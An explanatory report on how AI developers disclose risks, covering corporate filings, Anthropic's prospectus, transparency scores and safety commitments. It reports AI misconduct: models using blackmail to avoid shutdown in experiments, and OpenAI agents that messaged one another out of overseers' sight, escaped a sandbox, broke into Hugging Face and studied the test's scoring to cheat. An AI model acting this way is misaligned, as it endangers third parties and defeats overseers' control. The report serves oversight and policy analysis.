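A 10-K covers risks to the company, so a firm may discuss broader harms in other documents, such as ethics principles or sustainability reports. For *Unmitigated?*, Alexander Saeri and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group, studied the 100 largest listed companies in the world by market value in December 2025 and another 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected an annual report from each company and any other documents in which it discussed AI risks or its governance of AI, for a total of 539 documents.

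A language model then marked the passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks from an existing list, and people checked every result. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

Even so, 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of the 24 risks. An estimated 62% of the 1,000 largest acknowledged none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%), which implies a rate of about 65% among those outside the top 100.

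*Unmitigated?* found that about 38% of the world's largest companies acknowledged an AI risk, compared with 43% of the 10-K filers in the Maastricht study. The two studies count different things. A company that warned only about new AI laws or faster rivals would count in the Maastricht figure, but probably not in *Unmitigated?*, which lists harms that AI might cause. Many of the companies in the global sample also do not have to file a 10-K.

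Saeri and colleagues compared the companies' acknowledgements with the judgement of 272 experts on AI risk. The experts expected the most severe harm between 2025 and 2030 to come from five sources:

- dangerous capabilities;
- competitive dynamics, in which developers and states race ahead at the expense of safety;
- weapons and cyberattacks;
- the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI;
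- false information.

Almost no company acknowledged dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics or the concentration of power. The five risks that companies acknowledged most often were weapons and cyberattacks, discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy and the devaluation of human creativity. Companies may mention cyberattacks because they expect to be the victims, which is different from a developer warning that its own model could help attackers. For example, Baker Hughes, an energy technology company in the Maastricht sample, warned investors that attackers were becoming more sophisticated with the help of AI.

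Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if the experts considered their sector more vulnerable to it. But even in sectors that the experts called "extremely vulnerable", most companies did not mention the risk.

The experts assigned the most responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as regulators. Among those developers, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk and 15% acknowledged misalignment. Part of the gap may exist because anti-discrimination law is decades old and has led to many lawsuits, while misalignment has led to hardly any. The percentages could also come from as few as 13 companies, with 11 acknowledging discrimination and 2 acknowledging misalignment.

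More importantly for the study of superintelligence, the sample contains only listed companies. In December 2025 that excluded xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, the last two of which have written about misalignment at length. The 15% figure therefore describes companies such as Alphabet and Meta better than it describes frontier developers as a group. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, a company can also manage a risk without disclosing it, so silence in public documents does not prove neglect.

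The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis. The sample included some companies that fund MIT FutureTech.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's filing is much longer and more specific about AI than the filings in either study. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reports that its risk factors run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. The second-longest among the technology offerings Mills compared, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company. Quantum computers are not widely seen as a threat to civilisation, so a prospectus can evidently be very long for more ordinary reasons.

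In the most widely quoted sentence, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems in general pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without enough safeguards and oversight, but it gave no probability or date. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic said in the filing that the danger is greatest when such systems are "misused, replicated, weaponized" or left to act largely on their own.

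News reports tended to present this as a warning about Anthropic's own technology, but thezvi complained that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The passive voice leaves unclear who would misuse the systems or allow them so much autonomy. The technology companies in the Maastricht study wrote about social harms in a similar way.

Elsewhere, however, Anthropic wrote plainly about its own models and mistakes. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may fail to identify a capability it ought to restrict. It also said its defences against misuse might fail because attackers get round them, they go out of date, or someone disables them by accident.

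The filing includes at least one specific case of misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets around the world. The group succeeded in a few cases. Investors learn from this that the danger is real and roughly how large one episode was, which they couldn't learn from a warning that misuse "could" happen.

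CBS News quotes passages in which Anthropic warned that models could resist shutdown and might use "blackmail" to persuade people to "preserve the model's continued operation or access". The company added that misaligned behaviour could have more severe consequences as models gain autonomy.

Anthropic warned investors about the risks of both building self-improving AI and failing to build it. If its models help to build their successors, they could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". New models might also arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them and add safeguards. Yet by thezvi's reading, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. Both warnings may be true, but risk factors have no common scale, so the list doesn't show which outcome the company considers worse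 or what it would do if it had to choose between them.

Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", which gives a rough idea of the possible scale of harm. For shareholders, the risk is that claims could consume the company's assets. Once those assets ran out, victims might go without compensation, which is of more interest to the public than to the investors for whom Anthropic was writing.

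Buying these shares is also unusual because of how Anthropic is governed, as the cover of the filing shows. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The seven founders would together have 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake would choose most of the board. In principle, Anthropic's directors may put safety ahead of profit, and the company has to present that freedom in its prospectus as a risk to shareholders.

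It is harder to tell how much profit they would give up. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that frontier companies "must invest in safety and alignment". Accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development but not the share that goes to safety, so a reader cannot tell whether the budget matches the principle. A company reporting that share would also have to define safety research, because it could include work that makes a model more obedient and therefore easier to sell. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic did make a related commitment of $200 million to work with governments on changes in the economy and their effect on society.

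David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School who studies technology companies, told CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors' money for "a race to more autonomous AI" even though it admitted that safety might not keep up. He called this a governance issue with consequences for society. A company can disclose such a problem in its prospectus, but buyers of ordinary shares can do little to solve it when the founders hold most of the votes.

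### From draft to public company

Anthropic confidentially sent a draft filing to the SEC on 1 June 2026, then amended it five times before publishing the filing on 26 October, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. A table of contractual obligations was blank in all of those versions. An amendment on 2 November filled in the table, with a total of $895.4 billion, and added third-quarter results.

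Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the amendment also contained new text on AI safety. Kommersant's *Anthropic заявила о планах привлечь до $90 млрд на IPO* describes a later version, which gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share. In that version, Anthropic told investors that its models had in the past behaved unintentionally or autonomously, and had even taken harmful actions. Northfield, by contrast, warned investors of what could happen without disclosing that it already had.

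Hindustan Times reports that the October version already cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous systems can do, so Anthropic had not hidden such behaviour before the later version.

Outsiders can learn more about the changes from a company's earlier drafts and its correspondence with the SEC. Companies must publish their confidential drafts before they begin formal meetings with investors, so a researcher can compare the risk factors version by version. National Law Review compares drafts this way to look for signs of SEC pressure, but warns that some changes simply reflect new events or management's own choices. The SEC publishes its correspondence with a company no sooner than 20 business days after it finishes its review, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. The letters could show whether the SEC asked for more on safety or Anthropic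 volunteered it.

The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, and Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 the same day. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17% higher after their first day of trading. The 93 pages of warnings evidently did not deter buyers. They may have thought the danger was small, already taken it into account, or cared mainly about revenue, which had reached $16.3 billion in the first half of the year.

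Anthropic must now report material changes to its risk factors every quarter, and its first 10-K is due by the end of March 2027. If Anthropic copies the warnings unchanged into that report after a year with new incidents, readers will have some reason to suspect the warnings are boilerplate.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, the rocket company that now includes Anthropic's rival xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026 and raised about $75 billion. The length of its risk disclosures is hard to compare with Anthropic's because its 38 pages of risk factors had to cover rockets and satellites as well as AI. It would be better to compare their wording with what SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, says about AI. He told jurors in 2026 that AI could kill everyone. If he believes that, SpaceX's shareholders had as good a claim to hear it as Anthropic's shareholders did.

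OpenAI still sells its shares privately, so it has no public prospectus. It did not plan to go public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Private investors may receive warnings about risk, but outsiders learn what they are told mostly through leaks, which tend to be about money. For example, The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites sources who told Reuters that OpenAI had described accelerating growth to investors in October. An OpenAI prospectus would show whether a second developer with similar technology describes the risks in similar terms.

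### Investor wording beside public wording

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, spoke publicly on the same subjects in September 2026 after a colleague resigned in protest, City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) covers an earlier risk assessment by the company. The Jerusalem Post describes Anthropic's tests of models for "agentic misalignment", harmful behaviour by a model that can act on its own.

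| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | What Anthropic or its staff said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI systems without enough safeguards pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Hubinger: AI could kill all humans, with a risk of more than 10% within the next decade |
| Autonomous agents | Systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | Amodei, September 2026: within 6 to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet |
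| Blackmail | Models could use blackmail to stay in operation | Models did so in experiments |
| Chemical weapons | Bad actors might use AI models to build them | In tests, two Claude models knowingly gave small amounts of help |
| Safeguards | They may fail, go out of date or stop working by accident | Anthropic has the "strongest safeguards" |

On extinction, the public wording is more precise than the filing because it includes a number. Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low and that his concern was superintelligence. His estimate is one employee's view, while the filing is a statement by a company whose staff disagree, and a company that published a single figure would have to defend it in court. Anthropic could still have told investors that senior staff put the risk above 10%, since a statement of fact about its employees would have been much easier to defend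 than a forecast.

The comparison with Amodei's warning about agents should interest investors most. His forecast runs to September 2027, within the company's first year on the stock market. If agents took over the internet, they would badly damage an online business, no matter whose agents they were. An investor who reads only that autonomous systems "could" cause harm at scale has no reason to think it might happen next year rather than in the distant future. But Amodei made the prediction publicly, so the milder wording did not hide it from investors who followed the news.

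The word "could" leaves out detail from the blackmail experiments. According to The Jerusalem Post, models from other developers showed similar patterns, often disobeyed explicit instructions not to cause harm, and behaved worse when they concluded that a situation was real. Each of these findings bears on how likely the behaviour is outside a laboratory. The public assessment also gives more detail on help with chemical weapons. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 provided such help in certain computer-use tests, and Anthropic judged the overall risk low but not negligible. "Could" is still defensible in both cases if it refers to real use, since an experiment cannot establish what will happen there.

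The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern. Anthropic was more modest about its safeguards when it addressed investors than when it answered a critic in the press. The law can explain this, because a warning protects the company if a safeguard later fails, whereas a plaintiff could quote praise against it. The prospectus was therefore a better source on how the safeguards might fail than the company's public defence of them.

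Unlike the risk factors, Anthropic's periodic risk reports include a rating that can change. Webull reports that in one of them the company raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", partly because of greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Models could misbehave both before and after that change, so a risk factor could have kept the same wording.

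## What do safety reports and incident notices leave out?

A safety report can mislead readers even if every sentence is true. The company may have skipped an important test, withheld the result, or published the result with remarks that encourage readers to discount it. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* sorts such practices into four types, drawing on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries.

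### Four types of information management

Suppose that staff at Northfield, the invented developer, suspect that its model Harbor evades human control. The company could keep the public from learning this in four ways:

- **Information generation** means influencing what research takes place and how. Northfield might never run the test.
- **Information visibility** means controlling who sees the results, inside the company as well as outside. Northfield might run the test and show the result to three executives.
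- **Perceived information credibility** means shaping how people interpret evidence and how far they trust it. Northfield might publish the result but call the test unrealistic.
- **Information acknowledgment** means avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk. Northfield might publish the result and never concede that it points to a danger.

Any of these can be innocent. The test may really be unrealistic, for example.

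Historians can document such practices in the tobacco industry because its internal papers are now public. Cigarette makers funded research that favoured cigarettes, and their trade association, the Tobacco Institute, ran a "College of Tobacco Knowledge" that trained employees and allies to speak for the industry. *INDRA* (2026), which presents a tool for searching industry archives, reports 2,936 documents that mention the college. Industry lawyers also held seminars on "caution in writing". If employees never write down a danger, a court can't find a written record of it, and the company can more easily say that it did not know.

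Lawsuits eventually exposed what tobacco companies had known, and a settlement required them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes from this history that AI companies' internal risk assessments need to be open to outsiders, but that openness alone is not enough, because tobacco companies distorted public understanding even when the evidence was available.

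Much less is known about AI developers, because few of their internal documents have become public. On information generation, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares the tobacco industry's funding of academics with that of large technology companies. Funding gives a company some influence over which questions researchers study, but it is not evidence that any particular result changed. On credibility, Reuters reported in 2020 that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research. A positive tone may leave the data unchanged, but an author might also drop an awkward finding to achieve it, which would reduce visibility too. On acknowledgment, the Maastricht study found that Alphabet left dangerous capabilities out of its risk factors for 2024, although the company may have had a sound legal reason.

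The four types need different remedies. A whistleblower can reveal a hidden result but not the result of a test that nobody ran. Ezell and Bucknall's seven groups of policy options therefore include mandatory experiments as well as protection for people who report risks.

### What developers publish least

Outsiders can at least count what companies publish. Since 2023, a group of American university researchers has scored AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition, and the Brazilian magazine Exame still treated it as current in October 2026 (*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, 2026). The 2025 edition covers 13 companies and the main model each offered in May 2025. Thirty-four questions deal with the data, labour and computing power used to build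 the model, 30 with the model and its release, and 36 with its use afterwards.

Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and researchers compiled the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI, from public material. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then had a chance to object or publish more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. The scores therefore partly reflect how much effort each company put into answering.

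The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14 each. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the researchers then made the test harder. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged, so the latest average is not comparable with the 2024 one, though some headlines presented the drop as a collapse in openness.

There is better evidence that companies became less willing to cooperate. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, reports that 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Of those that declined, one said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another that its team was too busy, and a third that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The three highest scorers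 (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, which is hard to reconcile with that last reason. In 2025, even AI21 Labs stopped publishing the computing power and energy used in training, which it had disclosed in 2024.

The table shows the share of questions on each subject that five well-known developers answered adequately.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Average of all 13 |
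|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company obtained training data | 25% | 8% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 31% |
| Computing power and energy | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 11% | 26% |
| Capabilities | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 32% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
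| Monitoring after release | 57% | 71% | 43% | 29% | 0% | 43% |

Companies were most secretive about the size and content of their training data, where the average score was 15%. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from being open about their data, and that companies regard their computing power as a competitive advantage. Because IBM answered every question about both training data and computing power, they conclude that companies can choose whether to disclose this information.

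European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In 2026, the research group AIAL examined 80 of these summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency* and found that many were vague or incomplete.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested its risks before release and published the results at the time of release. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives, since good capability scores help sell a model and a published risk could be used in a lawsuit.

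Their broader statement that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities is true on average, but Anthropic and OpenAI both score higher on risks, partly because the questions on capabilities are demanding. One question is how far a model's training data overlaps with the tests used to judge it. A model that has already seen the test questions can score well without having the ability being tested. None of the 13 companies answered that question adequately.

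Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their safeguards work, so a reader of another company's system card may learn that a filter exists but not how often it fails. No company gave detailed figures on how much people use its main model, so if Northfield reported 40 cases of serious misuse, readers could not tell whether they came from 100,000 users or 100 million.

### What the index cannot show

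Every question is worth one point, so a company gets as much credit for publishing how much water it used in training as for publishing its risk tests. The questions about risk also let the company choose which risks to discuss, as Northfield did with its ten tests.

IBM's score needs the same caution. The company put the cost of one model in its Granite 3 family at about $10 million, a small fraction of what the leading developers spend. IBM has less to hide from competitors, and its model is less likely to pose a catastrophic risk. Wan and colleagues observe that developers say least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. Marquis and Toffel found the opposite pattern among polluters. The companies that did the most damage were less selective about what they disclosed. Scrutiny may explain the difference if environmental groups have made silence riskier for a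 steelmaker than it is for an AI developer. The comparison is inexact, though, because computing power is only a rough guide to danger.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) in the index, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from an excellent one.

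### Late and missing system cards

The delay in publishing a model card partly explains Google's score on risk. Its model in the index was Gemini 2.5, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a card, then published one 22 days later, on 16 April. In the meantime, Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model was generally available.

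OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its system card in August.

| Model | Release | Card | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | The release was experimental |
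| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | The model was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | August 2025 | – |

OpenAI's explanation is more persuasive. If a company has already published a system card for a stronger model, a weaker one probably adds little danger, and a long report on every minor release would make the important ones harder to find. But the argument depends on the new model being weaker in every way that matters, and GPT-4.1 was better at programming than the general-purpose model it improved on. If a company publishes no tests, readers have to take its word that the new model is weaker.

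Google's explanation is weaker because "experimental" described the company's plans for the model, while anyone with access, including people with bad intentions, could use it from the first day. If Google had finished its safety tests before release, as it said, it could have published a short summary right away and the full model card later.

A safety report published after a model's release is less useful. Journalists and researchers pay most attention to a model in its first days, and customers who have already built a product on it are less likely to give it up. Since January 2026, California has required a report at release for new frontier models, so what remains open to dispute is mainly which models the requirement covers.

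### When a better safety score is not a safety gain

A detailed system card published on time can still mislead if its safety tests mostly measure general capability. Richard Ren and colleagues investigated this in a 2024 paper titled, like Scholl's post, *Safetywashing*. More capable models do better on most tests, so a developer could raise its safety scores just by making its model more capable, then announce progress on safety without having done any safety research.

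Ren and colleagues proposed a way to check:

1. **Build a capability score.** Take many models and their results on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Combine the results with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted average on which the models differ most. Each model then has a single number for general capability.
2. **Correlate each safety test with it.** Rank the models by their safety results, with the safest at the top, and compare that order with their order on capability. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.
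3. **Interpret the correlation.** If it is close to 1, the safety test mostly tracks capability, so a higher score is weak evidence of any separate work on safety.

The table applies this to five invented models. A rank of 5 means the most capable, the most truthful or the most obedient.

| Model | Capability | Truthful answers | Obeying stop orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
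| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 2 |

For *n* models, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

With five models, the divisor is 120. On truthful answers, the squared differences from the capability ranks add up to 2, which gives a correlation of 0.90. On stop orders, they add up to 26, which gives a correlation of −0.30.

Suppose Northfield announces that Harbor's successor scores 8 points higher on truthful answers. If earlier models typically gained 7 points for the same increase in capability, only 1 point can be credited to safety work. An 8-point gain on the stop-order test would be much stronger evidence of safety work, because more capable models in this group score no higher on it.

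In 2024 Ren and colleagues found that scores on several widely used safety tests, including tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics, correlated highly with models' general capability. On a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models scored as less safe. These results come from models that are now several generations old and may not hold for current ones. The analysis can be repeated on new models, but someone would have to give them all the same tests, because companies choose different ones. IBM was the only developer in the transparency index that published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

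A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If a more capable model gives fewer wrong answers about medicine, its users are safer, however the company achieved it. The complaint applies to a company that takes credit for safety research it did not do, or that spends its safety budget on problems that would have shrunk anyway. A low correlation does not prove that a test is good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

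The cause of a correlation can also be hard to identify. The companies that build the most capable models may also spend the most on safety. Their models would then do well on measures of both capability and safety, even if capability alone had no effect on safety. Comparing versions of one model with and without safety training would separate the effect of that training from the effect of capability better than comparing models from different companies.

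### What OpenAI disclosed about Hugging Face, and when

Developers publish system cards when they release models, but they also use unreleased models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers should disclose how they use these models and what safeguards they apply, so that outsiders can find weaknesses the developers have missed.

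Three months later, in July 2026, one of these models was involved in a serious incident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report attributes much of the activity to a research model that only its own staff used, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

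Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the events behind the attack from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August. During a training run in May, agents started leaving messages for one another in an internal software system, which nobody had intended. Later they used a flaw to break into that system, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI deleted the messages and fixed the flaw. A week later, agents found a different flaw in the same system and reached the internet.

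| Event | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the victim knew | When the public was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages in an internal system | From May | By early July | OpenAI was the only one affected | By 5 August, from OpenAI |
| Agents break into that system and cause an outage | 26 June to 4 July | 4 July | OpenAI was the only one affected | By 5 August, from OpenAI |
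| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, through its own detection | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |

After the break-in at Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took a week to connect its own agents to the attack and disclosed this publicly one day later. Better monitoring would have shortened that first delay, while a stricter disclosure rule could have brought the announcement forward by a day at most.

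OpenAI knew on 4 July that its agents had broken into one of its own systems, but it did not describe this publicly until about a month later. It had reason to repair the flaw first, and no outsider had yet been harmed. But an earlier warning might have prompted other developers who train similar agents to check their own systems. It might also have made Hugging Face more alert, though nobody can know whether that would have stopped the attack.

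Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, according to Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026). Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said publicly that the attack seemed to come from a frontier developer. OpenAI then identified itself, but people were already looking for the culprit, so it's unclear whether OpenAI would have published anything if Hugging Face had stayed silent.

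### How the account changed

OpenAI labelled its 21 July findings preliminary and published the full report on 26 August (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*). METR published an independent investigation the same day. Comparing the July notice with the later accounts shows what an early notice can leave out without being false.

According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in July that its own security team had found the unusual activity. Willison's timeline shows that OpenAI learned from Hugging Face what that activity had led to. OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that the agents had obtained, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because someone had used them in the attack. A reader of the July statement could easily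 have thought that OpenAI's monitoring had achieved more than it had. OpenAI itself corrected that impression when it told the story in August.

The July notice also described the attackers as a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Both descriptions are correct, since many agents can run on the same model. But network defenders would want to know whether they faced one model acting alone or hundreds of agents working together, because these are different kinds of danger.

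The explanation of the agents' motives also changed. OpenAI said in July that the models had been looking for secret information they could use to cheat on the test. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. The difference affects how researchers might prevent a repeat, because hiding the answers better could guard against theft but would do little about agents that study the scoring.

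OpenAI called the break-in "unprecedented" in July. That was a fair description, since Hugging Face's chief executive also thought it might be the first of its kind. But readers couldn't tell from that word that agents had been misbehaving inside OpenAI since May. The full report has sections on that earlier activity and on third parties whose exposed credentials the agents had used in the attack.

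The report also includes the finding that the safeguards OpenAI applies to its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. This may reassure customers, but it also means that OpenAI had a safeguard able to catch the problem and was not using it in the research environment, where it was running a more capable model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's plan includes more monitoring of agents' written reasoning in that environment.

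The July notice was still worth publishing. OpenAI released it the day after learning of its own role, and said the notice was meant to help defenders understand what had happened. If OpenAI had waited until 26 August, when it had every fact, the public would have heard nothing for five more weeks. But early reports reach far more people than later corrections, so a company can reduce the harm from publishing early by stating in the first notice which questions are still unanswered.

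### Incidents that harm nobody

What counts as an incident largely determines whether the public hears about events like those of May. Two months before the attack on Hugging Face, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) recommended that reporting be "precisely scoped and tailored to specific impacts and outcomes". The recommendation has a sensible purpose, since agents constantly do odd things and an authority that received a report on each of them would have trouble finding the serious ones.

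But a definition based on harm would probably have excluded the messages that agents left for one another, because they damaged nothing. It might also have excluded the 4 July outage, because it affected only OpenAI's own system. Aviation regulators solved a similar problem by collecting near-miss reports separately from accident reports. An AI developer could likewise report only a few kinds of harmless event, such as any case where an agent gets past a barrier meant to contain it. The June break-in to OpenAI's internal system would have qualified.

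Developers have also promised to tell governments some things before any harm occurs. In July 2025, Anthropic's policy was to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed more than Anthropic's standard protection for ordinary models, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Google DeepMind wrote that it "aims to share information" with the appropriate authorities if a model reached one of its critical thresholds and posed a serious risk that the company had not reduced. Both promises depend on how capable a model is. A model could cause an incident that neither promise covers if it had passed its assessment, or had not been assessed because it was still in training. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages in May, while the company was still training the model.

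## Do companies keep the safety commitments they announce?

A company's promise to warn the government about a dangerous model is useful only if outsiders can tell whether the company kept it. Many promises are worded too loosely to check. A checkable commitment specifies an action, what triggers it, and a date, and it produces a result that outsiders can see.

If Northfield promised to "work tirelessly to keep Harbor under human control", nobody could show that it had broken its word. But a journalist could check a promise to have an outside laboratory test Harbor every quarter and publish the result, and to withdraw the model within seven days if it evades more than 1% of stop orders.

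The table shows how two real commitments score on the four points. The first comes from version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, and the second comes from a list of promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

| Point | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | "empowering trust and safety teams" |
|---|---|---|
| Named act | Yes: publish an assessment of the overall risk from its models | No: it could mean more staff, a bigger budget or a veto over releases |
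| Trigger | Yes: the passage of time | No |
| Date | Yes: at most six months between reports | No: the companies were to start immediately, but nothing is ever overdue |
| Visible result | Yes: the reports are online, with redactions | No: outsiders seldom see how much power a team has |
| Score | 4 | 0 |

A thin and evasive report published on time would also earn a perfect score, so the score means only that outsiders can check the promise. The same policy also commits Anthropic to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significant extra risk. This deadline is harder to check because Anthropic makes the determination in private, so outsiders don't know when the 30 days begin.

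### The White House commitments

Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments covered testing, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labelling AI-generated content, public reporting, research on social risks, and using AI to address problems such as climate change.

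*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that keep the original wording. It scores all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. It excludes leaks and news reports so that every company controls its own score.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff for evidence. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum. Part of their lead may come from the scoring method, because one indicator measures whether a company has a forum or mechanism for sharing information.

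Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17% (8 of a possible 48 points). Eleven companies scored zero, which means the researchers found no public evidence that they had done what they promised. These companies may still protect their weights but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories also build few models of their own and have little to guard.

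Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Their scores therefore measure how well companies documented their compliance rather than how well they complied. The study also cannot show that the promises changed any company's behaviour, since a company may have been doing the same things before it signed. The researchers recommend that six months after making a commitment, companies report what they did about each part of it.

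The wording gave companies another way to avoid the commitments. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any released at the time, including GPT-4, so on a strict reading it required nothing of a signatory that never built such a model. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Four more signed later. This promise does well on the four points, because anyone could check whether a company had published its framework by the deadline.

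In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve frameworks, which left eight signatories without one that it recognised. Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai signed in Seoul, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish a full framework. xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It promised a final version within three months but missed that date, TechCrunch reported in May 2025.

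In Seoul, the signatories also made the much larger promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, so counting published documents is a poor test of whether they have kept this promise.

### The AI Safety Index

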